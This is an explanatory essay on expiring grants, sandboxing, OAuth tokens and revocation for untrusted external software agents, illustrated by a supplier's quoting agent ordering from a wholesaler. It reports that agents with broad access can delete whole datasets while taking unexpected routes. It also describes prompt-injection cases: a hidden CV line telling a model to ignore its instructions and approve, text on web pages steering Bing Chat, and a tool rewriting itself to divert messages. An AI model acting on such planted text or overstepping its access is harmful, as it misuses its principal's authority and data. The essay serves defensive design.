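# Time-limited trust and sandboxing for untrusted external software agents

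## What it means to trust an outside software agent

Time-limited trust and sandboxing are two ways to handle programs that a computer system's operators neither run nor vouch for. Time-limited trust means giving such a program narrow permissions that expire after a set period unless someone renews them. Sandboxing means running the program in an environment that restricts which files, networks and services it can reach. Most of the underlying ideas date from the 1960s to the 1980s, when many people shared one large computer. They matter again because businesses now deploy software agents that read data, send messages and spend money with little human attention.

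A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes current agents as hybrids of ordinary software and AI models. In ordinary software, a developer largely fixes the sequence of steps in advance. In the most flexible agents, a large language model (a system trained to continue text) reads the task, drafts a plan, calls tools such as a file reader or a mail program, and revises the plan based on the results. Even the developer of such an agent cannot list in advance every request it will make.

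The *host* is the system that owns the resources and decides what an agent may do with them. A *principal* is the person, organisation or program in whose name an agent acts. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out much of this vocabulary, calls the principal "the unit of accountability". An *external agent* is one that someone other than the host runs or directs.

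Suppose a wholesaler buys from a supplier whose quoting agent offers to keep the wholesaler's shelves full. The agent asks the wholesaler's system, the host, for permission to read three stock tables (quantities on hand, deliveries under way and reorder levels) and to place orders of up to 5,000 euros in total. The supplier, which is the agent's principal, gains from over-ordering because the wholesaler pays for whatever the agent orders. The same database holds customers' prices and rival suppliers' quotes, which the agent has not asked for but the supplier would no doubt like to see.

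### Belief and authority

If the wholesaler's staff say they trust the quoting agent, they may mean they expect it to behave well, quoting real prices and ordering only what the warehouse needs. This expectation is a belief that rests on evidence and comes in degrees. They may also mean that the host lets the agent in, which is a matter of *authority*, the set of effects the agent is able and permitted to bring about. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "authority" in nearly the same way and calls delegating some of it under stated conditions a *grant*.

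Either kind of trust can exist without the other. Suppose that for a year the agent only sends quotes by e-mail, and a buyer at the wholesaler checks each one and never finds a mistake. The buyer's belief in the agent is strong, but the agent has no authority to read any of the wholesaler's tables or do anything else. The wholesaler then issues the grant. Six months later the supplier replaces the agent with a program from a contractor unknown to the wholesaler, and the new program signs in with the old credentials. It has the same authority as the old program, although the buyer's evidence is only about the old one.

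A simple calculation shows why the two should be considered separately. If *p* is the probability that the agent does harm while it holds the grant, and *L* is the largest loss that its authority permits, the expected loss is at most *p* × *L*. With *L* at 5,000 euros and *p* at 0.02, that is 100 euros. If the buyer has misjudged the agent and *p* is really 0.5, it is 2,500 euros, and even an agent that is certain to misbehave cannot cost more than 5,000 euros. These figures exclude harm from what the agent learns from the tables, which has no such cap. The host can only estimate *p*, but it can set *L*, provided that its limits hold.

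### Four sources of harm

An external agent may be hostile from the start, because its owner built it to cheat or to spy. The nearest figures concern tools rather than agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It reported that 82 per cent of the MCP servers were malicious in the first version it observed. That share is weak evidence of how common hostile tools are, because it presumably covers only servers the company had already flagged as suspicious, and Ox Security has a commercial interest in alarming numbers. It does suggest that most malicious tools are malicious from their first version.

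The agent may also be faulty. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute, describes how agents with broad access can try unexpected routes to a goal and delete entire datasets in the process. The quoting agent could make a more ordinary mistake, reading "10" as ten cases of 24 bottles when the warehouse meant ten bottles, and order 24 times too much.

A third possibility is that an outsider hijacks a sound agent by *prompt injection*, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply.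 Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form of the attack, in which the attacker has no direct access to the system but plants text where the system is likely to read it. They found that text hidden from a web page's user could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. For the quoting agent, the text might be in a manufacturer's product sheet or in a free-text remarks column of the wholesaler's own stock tables. Kim and colleagues add a variant in which the attacker plants false data rather than an instruction. For example, a filter that looks for suspicious commands would not detect a reorder level changed from 90 to 900.

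Lastly, the owner may change the agent after the host has vetted it. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration by the firm Invariant Labs in which a tool that offered a harmless "random fact of the day" later rewrote its own description to divert a user's WhatsApp messages. Even without malice, a supplier that moves its agent to a cheaper model gives the wholesaler a different agent from the one it tested.

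The host often cannot tell why an outside agent has made a bad request. For example, an order may arrive for 40 cases of floor cleaner at a price a third above last month's. The supplier may have built its agent to overcharge, the agent may have misread a unit, a sentence planted in the text it read may have changed its behavior, or last week's update may have made it charge more. In every case the host receives the same well-formed request for an amount inside the limit, with valid credentials that identify the sender but don't explain the price.

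The host also cannot settle the matter by inspecting the agent, because it runs on the supplier's machines. Ox Security found the same obstacle with tools. 67 per cent of the MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, where nobody else could verify the deployed code. The company could identify a source owner for only 70 per cent of the servers, against 93 per cent of packages in npm, the main JavaScript library. Sometimes the host does not know that it is dealing with an agent, because people give agents their own passwords and, as NIST points out, the agents can then pass for the user. The distinction still matters afterwards, when the wholesaler wants its money back or is deciding whether to deal with the supplier again, but it helps little at the moment of the request. The host therefore needs limits that hold whichever of the four is true.

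### Three rules from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder faced a similar difficulty. They wrote that the biggest complication in a shared computer was that the intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so they proposed eight design principles to make flaws rarer and less serious. Three of them apply most directly to external agents.

*Least privilege* means that every program should work with the smallest set of privileges its job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or an error. The same principle applies to agents. TechInformed reports that joint guidance from cyber security agencies in five countries, including the United States and Britain, warns that agents with excessive privileges can amplify a single compromise. It is hard to say what an agent's job requires because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, an agent can choose among several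 plans that need different permissions. The quoting agent could manage with two tables, quantities on hand and reorder levels, but with the third it can avoid ordering goods that are already on a lorry. The host therefore has to decide which plan it is willing to give the agent table access for.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that the host refuses everything it has not expressly allowed. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If the wholesaler keeps a list of forbidden tables and someone forgets to add the rival quotes, the agent can read them without anyone noticing. With a list of allowed tables, the supplier complains the same day if one is missing. Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, notes that the principle assumes that denying access is safe. That is usually true for a wholesaler, which can tolerate a refused order, but it might not be for a hospital pharmacy that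 is running out of a drug.

The third rule, *complete mediation*, requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since then.

To enforce the 5,000 euro limit, the *enforcement point* (the component outside the agent that every request must pass) has to keep a running total, because no single order reveals a breach. After two orders of 1,900 euros, the total is 3,800, which leaves room for an order of 1,200 but not another of 1,900. But if two orders of 1,200 arrive together and the host checks each against the 3,800 total, both pass, and the agent has spent 6,200. Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents system tracks budgets across a session,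 and its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time.

### The confused deputy

Even a host that checks every request can check the wrong thing. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic example, a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. The compiler collected usage statistics, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

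A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. In Hardy's example, a compiler had one authority from the user who ran it and another from its licence, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy also remarks that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. That ought to worry anyone who vets a program once and widens its permissions later, because they judged the program with its old authority.

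The wholesaler could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose its system offers an export service that turns tables into spreadsheets and can read the whole database. The quoting agent asks it for the rival quotes. If the host checks only whether the export service may read that table, it will allow the export, and the spreadsheet will go to the supplier. The host has to check the agent's authority instead. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and carries the permission to use it. A user who holds no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

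### Why enforcement must sit outside the model

Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but David C argues that a language model cannot, and calls it an "inherently confusable" deputy. He compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely because a database engine processes commands and data differently, and they can specify which is which. A language model has no such division. It takes in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

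A spending limit written into a model's instructions is therefore weak, because the model reads an attacker's text in the same stream and may follow that instead. Filters that block known phrases fail because an attacker can always rephrase. Training may not solve the problem either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a case in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. The wholesaler also does not run the external supplier's model and cannot see its instructions, so any rule it sends is only a request. If the wholesaler used a language model to decide which orders to accept, the quoting agent's messages could confuse that model too. David C therefore recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that gives the same answer regardless of the message text.

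*Trustworthy Agent Network* (Yao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim formally. Let δ(*s*, *a*) be the state that a system reaches from state *s* when an agent takes action *a*. Trust is "baked in" if δ(*s*, *a*) is safe for every safe *s* and every *a*, and merely "bolted on" if a monitor inspects outcomes and might miss an unsafe one. The first guarantee is useful because it covers every action, so it doesn't depend on what the agent chooses or what anyone believes about the agent. The contrast seems less sharp than the paper suggests, because a monitor that never erred would produce the same safe states. In practice, the difference is whether the check needs judgement. Ordinary code can determine whether an order takes the total past 5,000 euros, but deciding whether the warehouse needs 40 cases of floor cleaner takes judgement. Yao and colleagues concede that an authorised agent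 can carry out a harmful plan without exceeding its privileges.

Model-based filters and human reviewers are therefore still useful, because they may catch a bad order that the rules allow, but they will miss some. When a model's output drives tools, David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the quoting agent, that means an attacker could order 5,000 euros of goods that nobody needs and copy three stock tables. The wholesaler should issue the grant only if it could tolerate both.

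## How a time-limited grant works

The wholesaler's grant limits what the quoting agent can read and spend. It should also end by itself, because the supplier's machine may crash, lose its connection or never report that the agent has finished. Designers of shared file systems faced the same problem in the 1980s. The solution Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed in *Leases* works much like an expiring permission does today.

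### The lease

Gray and Cheriton considered a file server and a group of workstations. Each workstation has a cache, which holds copies of files it has used so that it doesn't have to fetch them again. A copy is only safe to use if nobody has changed the original. Some earlier systems checked with the server every time a program opened a file, which was reliable but put a heavy load on the server. Others let a workstation rely on its copy until the server withdrew permission, much like a lock that lasts until its holder releases it. This put less load on the server but caused problems when a workstation crashed or the network failed. The server then had to either block everyone who wanted to change the file, possibly forever, or allow the change and leave the workstation with an outdated copy. The later version of Andrew, a file system from Carnegie Mellon University, allowed the change,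 so a workstation that had lost contact could use old data for up to ten minutes before its next routine check.

A lease gives its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". When a workstation fetches a file, the server sends a lease with it that lasts, for example, ten seconds. During that time, the server lets nobody change the file without the workstation's approval. If a program reads the file again after five seconds, the workstation uses its copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, the workstation has to renew the lease before it can use its copy again, and the server sends a new version if the file has changed.

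If someone wants to change the file during the term, the server asks every leaseholder for approval, and each workstation that approves discards its copy. If one doesn't answer, the server waits until the lease runs out and then makes the change. It issues no new leases on the file in the meantime, since otherwise a popular file might never become free. A dead workstation can therefore delay others by ten seconds at most. To recover from its own crash, the server only needs a record of the longest term it had granted, and it waits that long before accepting changes.

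### Choosing the term

Gray and Cheriton worked out how the length of the term affects the number of messages the server handles. Suppose that *N* workstations each read a file *R* times a second and change it *W* times a second, and that *S* of them hold a copy whenever someone changes it. The server grants a term *T*. The workstation can use only part of it, because the lease takes a time *d* to arrive and the two clocks may disagree by up to *ε*. The usable term is

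*t* = max(0, *T* − *d* − *ε*).

Each renewal takes two messages, a request and a reply. It covers the read that prompted it and about *Rt* later ones. A change to a shared file takes *S* messages: one that goes to all the holders at once, and *S* − 1 approvals, because the workstation making the change has already approved it. The server therefore handles

2*NR* / (1 + *Rt*) + *NSW*

messages a second, compared with 2*NR* if it grants no leases and every read needs a check.

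Leases on a shared file save messages only if workstations read it much more often than they change it. Suppose *S* workstations share the file, and each reads it *R* times and changes it *W* times a second. With *α* = 2*R*/(*SW*), leases save messages when *α* is greater than 1 and the usable term *t*, in seconds, is greater than 1/(*R*(*α* − 1)). For example, if ten workstations each read the file once a second and change it every ten seconds, *α* is 2 and any usable term above one second helps. If each changes it every four seconds, *α* is 0.8 and no term is long enough. A very short term is worse than none, because if the lease runs out before it reaches the workstation, the server still has to request approvals and reads are no faster.

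The two researchers applied the formula to V, an experimental operating system at Stanford, where a workstation read files 0.864 times a second. With a ten-second term, the messages needed to keep copies up to date fell to about 10 per cent of their level without leases. Those messages had made up 30 per cent of the server's traffic, so total traffic fell by 27 per cent, to only 4.5 per cent above its level with an endless lease. For files shared by ten workstations, the predicted fall was 20 per cent. Over a slower network, where a message and its reply took 100 milliseconds, responses were 10.1 per cent slower with a ten-second term than with an endless lease, and 3.6 per cent slower with a thirty-second term.

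The measurements came from one workstation rebuilding one program, so the figures for shared files are estimates. But the real reads came in bursts, and short terms worked even better in a simulation of those reads than the formula predicted.

The same arithmetic applies to renewing a grant. If the quoting agent makes two requests a minute and the grant lasts one minute, about a third of its requests need a renewal first. With a fifteen-minute lifetime the share is 3.2 per cent, and with eight hours it is 0.1 per cent. Going from fifteen minutes to eight hours therefore avoids a renewal for only about 3 per cent of requests, but a thief could use a stolen credential for 32 times as long. The formula only counts messages, so the wholesaler can't use it to decide how short the lifetime should be for an agent that may do harm while the grant lasts.

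### Clocks and dishonest holders

The server and the workstation each decide by their own clock when a lease is over. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the server may let someone change a file while the workstation still relies on its copy, which can produce wrong data. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals, because the workstation treats the lease as over before the server does. The clocks only have to run at nearly the same rate, even if they show different times of day, because the server can send the term as a duration.

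Gray and Cheriton's guarantee also requires workstations to follow the rules. It covers crashes, lost messages and broken connections, but not certain *Byzantine failures*, in which a component behaves arbitrarily and may send false information. Assuming that workstations follow the rules is reasonable for a file cache, since a workstation that ignores the end of its lease mostly harms its own users. But a hostile agent could benefit from ignoring the end of its grant, so the host can't rely on the agent to stop. On every request, the host's enforcement point has to check the grant's expiry time against the host's own clock.

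With the check in the host's hands, different clock errors become dangerous:

| Clock error | Lease, where the holder stops by itself | Grant, where the host checks each request |
|---|---|---|
| Host's or server's clock runs fast | Unsafe: others may change the file too early | Wasteful: the host refuses valid requests |
| Host's or server's clock runs slow | Wasteful: extra renewals | Unsafe: the host accepts an expired grant |
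| Holder's clock runs fast | Wasteful: extra renewals | Wasteful: extra renewals |
| Holder's clock runs slow | Unsafe: the holder uses an old copy | Wasteful: the agent sends requests that the host refuses |

The supplier controls the agent's clock, but that clock no longer affects safety. The host still has to synchronize the clocks on its own machines if one issues grants and another checks them. The checking software often allows a small margin for disagreement between clocks, which adds to the grant's lifetime. A five-minute grant with a one-minute margin lasts six minutes.

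### What the grant records

Many services now issue such grants under OAuth 2.0, a family of standards for giving a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. An *authorisation server* gives the agent a *token*, a piece of data that represents the grant. The agent sends the token with every request, and the enforcement point checks it. If the authorisation server signs the token, the agent can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

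The wholesaler's grant to the quoting agent might look like this at ten in the morning:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grant number | 4471 |
| Subject | The quoting agent |
| Principal | The supplier |
| Audience | The wholesaler's stock and ordering service |
| Scope | Read quantities on hand, deliveries under way and reorder levels; place orders |
| Spending limit | 5,000 euros in total, including all renewals |
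| Token issued | 10:00 |
| Token expires | 10:15 |
| Whole task | From 09:00 to 17:00 at the latest |
| Key | Fingerprint of the agent's public key |

The *subject* is the agent that may use the grant, and the principal is the supplier. In Help Net Security's interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, explains why the two need separate entries. An agent that borrows a person's login can reach everything that person can, and the logs don't show which of them acted. He would give every agent its own identity. When an agent works on a task for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both are allowed to do. Suppose a sales representative at the supplier who may sell only drinks starts the quoting agent for a single order. The agent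 then can't sell floor cleaner on her behalf, even though its own grant covers it.

The *audience* is the service for which the token is valid. Suppose the wholesaler also uses an outside company to track deliveries, and the agent sends that company a token. If the token were valid everywhere, the company could use it to place orders with the wholesaler. If the wholesaler's ordering service checks the audience field, it will reject a token whose audience is the tracking company.

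Scope is harder to express because a traditional OAuth scope is a short label such as "place orders", with no room for an amount or a list of tables. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, a later addition to OAuth that lets a program request more detailed permissions. The wholesaler could use it to record the three tables and the 5,000-euro limit. The enforcement point still has to keep the running total, because a signed token containing the limit can't record what the agent spends after the token is issued.

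The enforcement point stops accepting the token at its expiry time. The issue time shows how old the token is, which is useful after an incident. If the supplier reports a break-in at 10:05, the wholesaler can refuse every token issued before then without identifying the stolen ones.

### Proof of possession

Without the key entry, the grant would be a *bearer token*, which anyone who obtains a copy can use. NIST reports that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and an agent that carries tokens between many tools gives thieves more chances to copy them.

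*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues), published as the internet standard RFC 9449, ties a token to a cryptographic key. The agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and sends the public one when it asks for a token. The authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the agent uses its private key to sign a short proof containing the type of request, the address it is for, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce a valid proof. The enforcement point checks the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint in the token, and checks that the proof is recent and matches the request. If it also stores the unique numbers, it can reject a reused proof.

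The proof does not cover the contents of the request. It shows that the holder of the key sent something to the ordering address at 10:07, but not whether the order was for 400 euros or 4,000. Encryption normally protects the contents in transit, but if the supplier sends its traffic through an intermediary that decrypts it, the intermediary could change the amount without invalidating the proof.

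The scheme also can't help if an attacker controls the agent. Malicious code running inside the agent can sign anything with the agent's key. It may also sign proofs with later times on them, which the attacker can use after losing access. A host can prevent this by sending the agent a fresh random value from time to time and requiring it in the proof. The host has no similar defense against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still has its key and signs its bad orders correctly. The proof also doesn't show whether the supplier has replaced the program that the wholesaler's staff tested.

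Some companies keep credentials out of an agent's reach by using a proxy, a separate program that adds them to outgoing requests. Thakker recommends this, but warns that a proxy that adds credentials to any request becomes a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority. He also recommends giving the proxy a list of permitted destinations and keeping separate credentials for each agent. The wholesaler can ask the supplier to do the same, but can't check whether the supplier does.

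### Exchanging one token for another

An order may involve several of the wholesaler's own services. When the quoting agent places one, the ordering service has to enter it in the purchasing ledger. It could pass the agent's token on to the ledger, but Thakker points out that a forwarded token can be stolen from any service it passes through. If the ordering service used its own broad permissions instead, it would be a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

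*Token exchange* is a third option. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) describes how a service can trade one token for another. The ordering service sends the agent's token to the authorisation server, proves its own identity and asks for a token that it can use at the ledger. The authorisation server checks the token and the service's identity, and applies the wholesaler's rules. It then issues a token with the ledger as its audience, perhaps with permission only to enter this one order.

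The standard allows two forms of the new token. An *impersonation* token names only the quoting agent, so the ledger can't detect that the ordering service is involved. A *delegation* token names the quoting agent as the party whose authority is being used and the ordering service as the *actor*, the party using it. Delegation is better for an external agent because the ledger's records show both names.

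The token exchange standard lets the authorisation server issue a new token that is no narrower than the old one and expires at a different time. If the ordering service made an exchange at 10:14 and received a token valid for an hour, the agent's authority at the ledger would last until 11:14, even if the original token expired sooner. The wholesaler has to configure its server to apply the earlier deadline to the new token.

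### Four ways to set a limit

A clock-time limit is the easiest to enforce, because the enforcement point needs only the token and a clock. But it doesn't restrict how much the agent does in that time. At ten requests a second, the quoting agent could make 9,000 requests in fifteen minutes.

A limit on the number of uses would stop that, although a single request may still copy a whole table. The enforcement point also needs a counter, and lost messages can make its count wrong. If the host accepts an order but its reply never reaches the agent, the agent can't tell whether to try again, and a second attempt may count as another use or buy the goods twice. To avoid this, the agent can number each order so that the host recognises a repeat.

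For orders, a spending limit is the most useful of the four because it caps the wholesaler's loss directly. It doesn't restrict what the agent can read, and unspent money stays available. If the agent orders 600 euros of goods on Monday and everyone then forgets about the grant, whoever controls the agent six months later can still spend the remaining 4,400 euros.

The wholesaler could also end the grant when the task is finished. This fits the purpose best, because the agent has no need to place orders once the shelves are full. But the wholesaler shouldn't rely on the agent to declare the task finished, since a hostile agent would never do it. It should use an event it can observe itself, such as the warehouse staff booking in the delivery. The delivery might never arrive, so the grant needs a clock limit too. The wholesaler would probably want all of these limits except the one on uses,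 with the grant ending as soon as it reaches any of them.

The grant in the example has two time limits, fifteen minutes for the token and eight hours for the whole task. The fifteen-minute limit restricts how long a stolen token is useful, but it does little to limit the agent, which can request a new token each time one expires. Under OAuth, an agent often does this with a *refresh token*, a second credential that lasts longer than the first. Thakker remarks that a refresh token stored next to a short-lived token is effectively a long-lived secret. If tokens renew automatically with no end date, the agent has permanent access, however soon each token expires.

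At every renewal, the authorisation server should therefore set the new token to expire after fifteen minutes or at the end of the task, whichever comes first. If the task ends at 17:00, a token issued at 16:50 lasts only ten minutes. The spending total must also carry over from one token to the next. If each token came with a fresh limit of 5,000 euros, an agent that renewed every fifteen minutes from 09:00 to 17:00 would receive 32 tokens and could spend 160,000 euros. The host can prevent this by recording the total under the grant number, which doesn't change when the agent renews.

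### One request from start to finish

Suppose the agent has already ordered goods for 1,900 euros, and at 10:07 it orders 60 cases of lemonade at 20 euros each. It sends the order with its token and a freshly signed proof. The enforcement point verifies the authorisation server's signature on the token, then checks that the audience is the ordering service and that the time is before 10:15. It then checks the proof against the key. The scope includes placing orders, and the new total would be 3,100 euros, which is below the limit. The enforcement point reserves the 1,200 euros before it handles any other order, then lets the request through and records the agent, the principal, the grant number and the amount. The ordering service exchanges the token for one that the ledger accepts and enters the order.

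At 10:16 the agent sends another order with the same token. The enforcement point refuses it without checking the amount, because the token has expired. The agent requests a new token, and the authorisation server checks that grant 4471 is still in force and issues one that lasts until 10:31. The agent's second attempt succeeds if the amount is within the spending limit.

An order that arrives one second before the expiry time is less clear-cut, because the ledger may not process it until afterwards. The wholesaler could accept any order that arrived in time, or it could check the time again just before the ledger commits the order. Checking again is stricter but causes more puzzling failures. The stricter rule seems better for a long download from the stock tables, because otherwise an agent could start one just before the deadline and keep receiving data long after it.

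### What the standards still lack

The wholesaler can build most of this grant from existing standards, but agreement on how to use them for agents is recent and incomplete. NIST opened a project on the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project received about 650 responses by e-mail, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when such work begins. More respondents wanted to adapt the existing standards than to start afresh.

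*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten tenets, which the responses had helped to shape. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for, and investigators should be able to trace that identity back to whoever launched the agent. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes are higher. The system should keep the rules on what an agent may do separate from the agent's decisions about what to try, and should log its actions in a form that reveals tampering and that the agent can't alter. Several of these requirements have to work together to stop a confused deputy, for instance, which takes delegation, least privilege, separate policy and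 deterministic access decisions.

NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. Tracing an agent's authority is one likely gap. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, find a related problem when services exchange tokens several times in a row. A token can list the earlier actors, but there are no common rules for preserving or checking that list. Both documents are draft proposals, which lapse after about six months unless revised.

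Human approval is probably another gap. NIST said in August that there may be no standards for when an agent should ask a person, and that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. Efforts to give consumers' agents credentials tied to the user's identity are also at an early stage.

The security of the Model Context Protocol can depend heavily on whether developers use its protections. The June 2025 revision of its authorisation specification required clients to name the server for which they wanted a token, and servers to reject tokens meant for anyone else. But it left authorisation as a whole optional, so a developer could follow the protocol and check no tokens at all. The protocol also has a feature called *elicitation*, through which a person can be asked for more information during a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to ask for passwords,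 although the protocol advises against requesting sensitive information this way. If a buyer at the wholesaler answered such a request with her own password, the quoting agent could sign in as her without using the grant, and the grant's limits of fifteen minutes and 5,000 euros would not apply.

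## How a grant ends: expiry, revocation and what neither can undo

A grant ends by *expiry* when its lifetime runs out and by *revocation* when someone ends it early. Expiry needs only a clock. At 10:15 the wholesaler's enforcement point stops accepting the quoting agent's token, even if the network is down and no staff are available. For revocation, a person or a monitoring program has to detect a problem and issue the revocation, which then has to reach every service that accepts the grant.

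Expiry is also safer than revocation when a message gets lost. If a renewal is lost, the agent loses access it should have kept and the supplier soon complains, whereas a lost revocation leaves the agent with access, which the supplier may have no reason to mention. But expiry can't respond to events. If the supplier reports a break-in at 10:05, whoever controls the agent can use its token for another ten minutes unless the wholesaler revokes it. The wholesaler therefore needs revocation as well, with expiry limiting the damage when revocation fails.

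Revocation is easiest for a host that both issues and checks its grants. The enforcement point can look up grant 4471 in the host's records at every request and refuse the grant as soon as a buyer cancels it. Revocation can take longer to take effect when many services check grants and store the answers to save time. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports a test in which an enforcement point polled a revocation service every five seconds and kept each answer for up to five seconds. After a revocation, the enforcement point took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at most, to start refusing all requests. In 1,000 further trials, it lost contact with the revocation service, and each time it refused requests once its stored answer had expired.

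The number of requests that get through after a grant is revoked is roughly the agent's request rate multiplied by the delay before the service learns of the revocation. At ten requests a second and a delay of 2.6 seconds, that is 26 requests. Some can get through even if the revocation is sent immediately, because the message takes time to arrive. In a simulated bank in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), about 15 operations still got through on average when messages took ten time steps to arrive. If a service can check every part of a token without contacting anyone, revocation becomes "extremely hard or even impossible", according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026).

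### What happened with web certificates

Web browsers have had this problem for decades. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as a bank's web address. It is issued by a *certificate authority*, an organisation whose signature browsers accept. A certificate can be unsafe to trust before its expiry date, for example if a thief copies the site's private key or a fraudster obtains a certificate in the bank's name.

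One remedy is the *certificate revocation list*. The authority publishes a signed, dated list of the serial numbers of cancelled certificates, and the browser downloads it to check a certificate against it. *Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, 2012) explained why this worked badly. The lists could grow to megabytes, so browsers kept old copies instead of fetching new ones. An earlier study had found that more than 30 per cent of revocations came within two days of issue, so an authority that published its list once a week would leave many of those certificates in use for days.

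With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser checks one certificate at a time. The answers are short, but 91.7 per cent of lookups in one study took more than a tenth of a second. The lookups could also show the certificate authority which sites people visited. Browsers typically stored an answer for a few days, so a revocation could take that long to take effect. Answers could also be wrong. The status service of DigiNotar, a certificate authority, still reported certificates as good well after attackers had broken in.

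The most serious weakness was that most browsers *failed open*, accepting the certificate without a warning if they got no answer. They did this because a traveller at an airport, for example, may have to enter card details on a payment page before the network lets any other traffic through, including the check on that page's own certificate. But certificates are supposed to protect people from an attacker who controls the network, and that attacker can block the check.

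### How recent the evidence must be

Rivest argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998) that whoever accepts a certificate should decide how recent the evidence must be, because the acceptor bears the risk of a wrong decision. One of his examples is an electronic badge checker at the door of a sensitive room, which may require proof of employment no more than a day old. A weekly revocation list can't provide that. Rivest proposed that the employee fetch a newer certificate and present it at the door. The company can refuse to issue one to somebody it has fired, so it doesn't have to send a cancellation to the badge checker.

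He also disliked the usual promise that a certificate is good until its expiry date "unless, of course, you hear that it has been revoked". He proposed a certificate with three phases: it would be guaranteed at first, then probably valid for a period in which a careful acceptor might ask for a newer one, and then expired. The quoting agent's token might be guaranteed for one minute and probably valid for the next fourteen. The wholesaler could then let the agent read the stock tables for the full fifteen minutes but ask for a fresh token before accepting an order for 1,000 euros.

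In *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation* (2001), Li and Feigenbaum agreed that the acceptor should set the requirement, but thought that Rivest's probable phase did not remove the main difficulty. They call this difficulty *temporal nonmonotonicity*, meaning that a certificate that is valid now may become invalid later. To conclude that nobody has revoked a certificate, the acceptor needs complete and current information about revocations, but no distributed system can deliver perfectly current information to everyone.

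They therefore suggest reading a certificate as a dated statement of what the issuer believed when it issued the certificate, namely that the contents would hold from *t*₁ to *t*₂. That the issuer believed this remains true whatever happens later. Each check that finds no revocation gives the acceptor a more recent date of confirmation, *f*. At time *u*, the acceptor can rely on the certificate if

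*t*₁ ≤ *u* ≤ *t*₂ and *f* ≥ *u* − *d*,

where *d* is the oldest confirmation it will tolerate. Suppose the wholesaler's ledger last confirmed grant 4471 at 10:04 and an order arrives at 10:07. If *d* is five minutes, the ledger can accept the order, and if *d* is one minute, it has to check again first. This doesn't make news travel any faster, but it does tell the acceptor how old its evidence is. Revocation then becomes a way of controlling risk, in which fresher evidence costs more messages.

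A dated confirmation is also safer than relying on the issuer to send revocation notices. An acceptor that never receives a notice will keep accepting the grant, because it cannot distinguish a lost notice from no revocation.

Li and Feigenbaum also advise against suspending certificates and reactivating them later, because an auditor would have to reconstruct every change to know whether a certificate was valid on a given day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) instead gives agents a suspended state, separate from retirement. I think this is right for the wholesaler, but only because of the paper's reasons for revoking an agent. They include a changed prompt or model, a leaked credential and an unusual pattern of calls, and several of these are grounds for suspicion more than proof. A buyer will probably act sooner if she can pause the agent while she asks the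 supplier what happened. The auditing problem is also smaller for one host that logs every suspension itself than for thousands of browsers with different information.

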